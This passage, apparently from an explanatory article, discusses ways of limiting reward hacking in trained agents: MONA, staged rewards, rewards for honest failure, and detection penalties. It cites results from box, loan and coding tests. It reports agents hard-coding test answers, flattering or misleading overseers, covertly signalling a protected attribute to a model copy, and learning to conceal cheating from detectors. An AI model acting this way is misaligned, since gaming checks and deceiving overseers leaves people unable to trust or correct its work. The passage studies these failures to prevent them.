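MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming test, a model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and a model can flatter someone in a single reply. The agent also still gains by misleading the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues hope that people can catch these shorter cheats more easily, but this requires steps small enough to judge.

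The overseer's approval must also not depend on what actually happens next. In one version of the loan test, the researchers estimated the value of each rewritten application by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the outcome. The model learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. This requirement conflicts with using later results to catch work that looks good but fails, because rewarding an agent for results gives it a reason to arrange results that only look good.

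MONA reduces performance because the agent will miss strategies that nobody understands, both good and bad. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. Under MONA, an overseer who didn't see the point of the move would not have rewarded it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

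The agent won't learn the task unless the overseer's forecasts are good enough. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reused the environment with the boxes. In data released with the original study, a neural network trained with ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of runs. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model trained to predict it. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time.

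That agent trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million for the original ones, so it may just not have learned much. An agent that mostly fails to move the boxes will also fail to cheat with them. The pilot doesn't show whether an imperfect overseer can teach the task without bringing back the cheating.

### Paying more for the alternatives

Making honest work easier also helps. In a small coding model, easier training problems delayed or prevented cheating. Splitting a hard task into parts can have a similar effect. Suppose a task has ten stages, and honest work succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the agent gets a reward only at the end, honest work succeeds about 35% of the time, so a cheat that works 60% of the time earns more reward on average. If the agent gets a reward for each stage, honest work earns more, because it succeeds at each stage 90% of the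 time and the cheat only 60%.

The overseer then has ten results to judge instead of one, and all ten can look fine even when the whole is not. In the loan test, the rewritten application and the final decision each seemed acceptable, but the cheat lay in the connection between them. An agent could also repeat a reusable cheat at every stage. Splitting a task helps most when the parts are easier to check than the whole and an agent can't use the same trick on all of them.

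When the agent can't do a task, its only alternative to cheating is to admit failure. The reward for admitting failure, *X*, has to be higher than the reward for cheating, but not so high that the agent stops trying on tasks it can do. In the original example, influence was worth 45 points and honest work on the easy task was worth 80. If *X* is between 45 and 80, the agent does the easy task and admits failure on the hard one. It cheats on the hard task if *X* is below 45 and gives up on both tasks if *X* is above 80.

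That range shrinks when judges are easy to fool. When a judge caught only 30% of polished failures, a reward high enough to beat cheating left the agent little reason to try the task first. If a critic raises the catch rate to 80%, and honest attempts still succeed half the time, a reward just above 0.2 of the value of approval beats cheating, and a serious attempt adds about 0.4 more on average. Better judging therefore allows a smaller reward for honest failure, which makes the agent less likely to skip the task.

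Agents could also claim the credit by making excuses. An overseer can check a report of a missing file in seconds, but checking that a problem has no solution may be as hard as solving it. Rewarding reports that name a specific obstacle, and giving little credit for a bare statement of failure, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Giving models permission to stop can work even when stopping earns no reward, as it did for two of the three models in ImpossibleBench. OpenAI moved towards an explicit reward after the break-in at Hugging Face. In August 2026 it listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the break-in and said it was extending its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when necessary. OpenAI was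 also building training environments that teach models to keep to their original task and permissions when they come across exposed passwords or persuasive fellow agents. The announcement gave no results for the graders, so it doesn't show whether rewarding honest failure reduces cheating.

### Raising the expected penalty

Detection lowers the value of influence by *d*·*L*, the probability of detection times the penalty, so it deters an agent only to the extent that it leads to a penalty. In the original example, where the penalty is 50 points, raising detection from 20% to 80% would cut the value of influence from 45 points to 15. An agent that can't do the task would then admit failure if that earned more than 15 points.

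A larger penalty can deter cheating with less detection, but only if the detector rarely accuses honest agents. With a 500-point penalty, detecting only 20% of cheating makes influence worth −45 points on average. If the detector also wrongly flags 5% of honest work, honest work loses an average of 25 points, which lowers the value of the easy task from 80 to 55. If admitting failure earns 60 points, the agent will do that instead of the easy task.

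Detection deters a reusable cheat more strongly if the developer also repairs the flaw. If the cheat is worth 49 points per task and 20 tasks remain, an agent that is caught would lose 980 points of future reward on top of the penalty. The lost reward matters only to an agent that plans across tasks, but the repair works on any agent. Using a detector's verdicts as part of the training reward is risky because an agent may learn to conceal the behaviour instead of giving it up, as Farquhar and colleagues warn.
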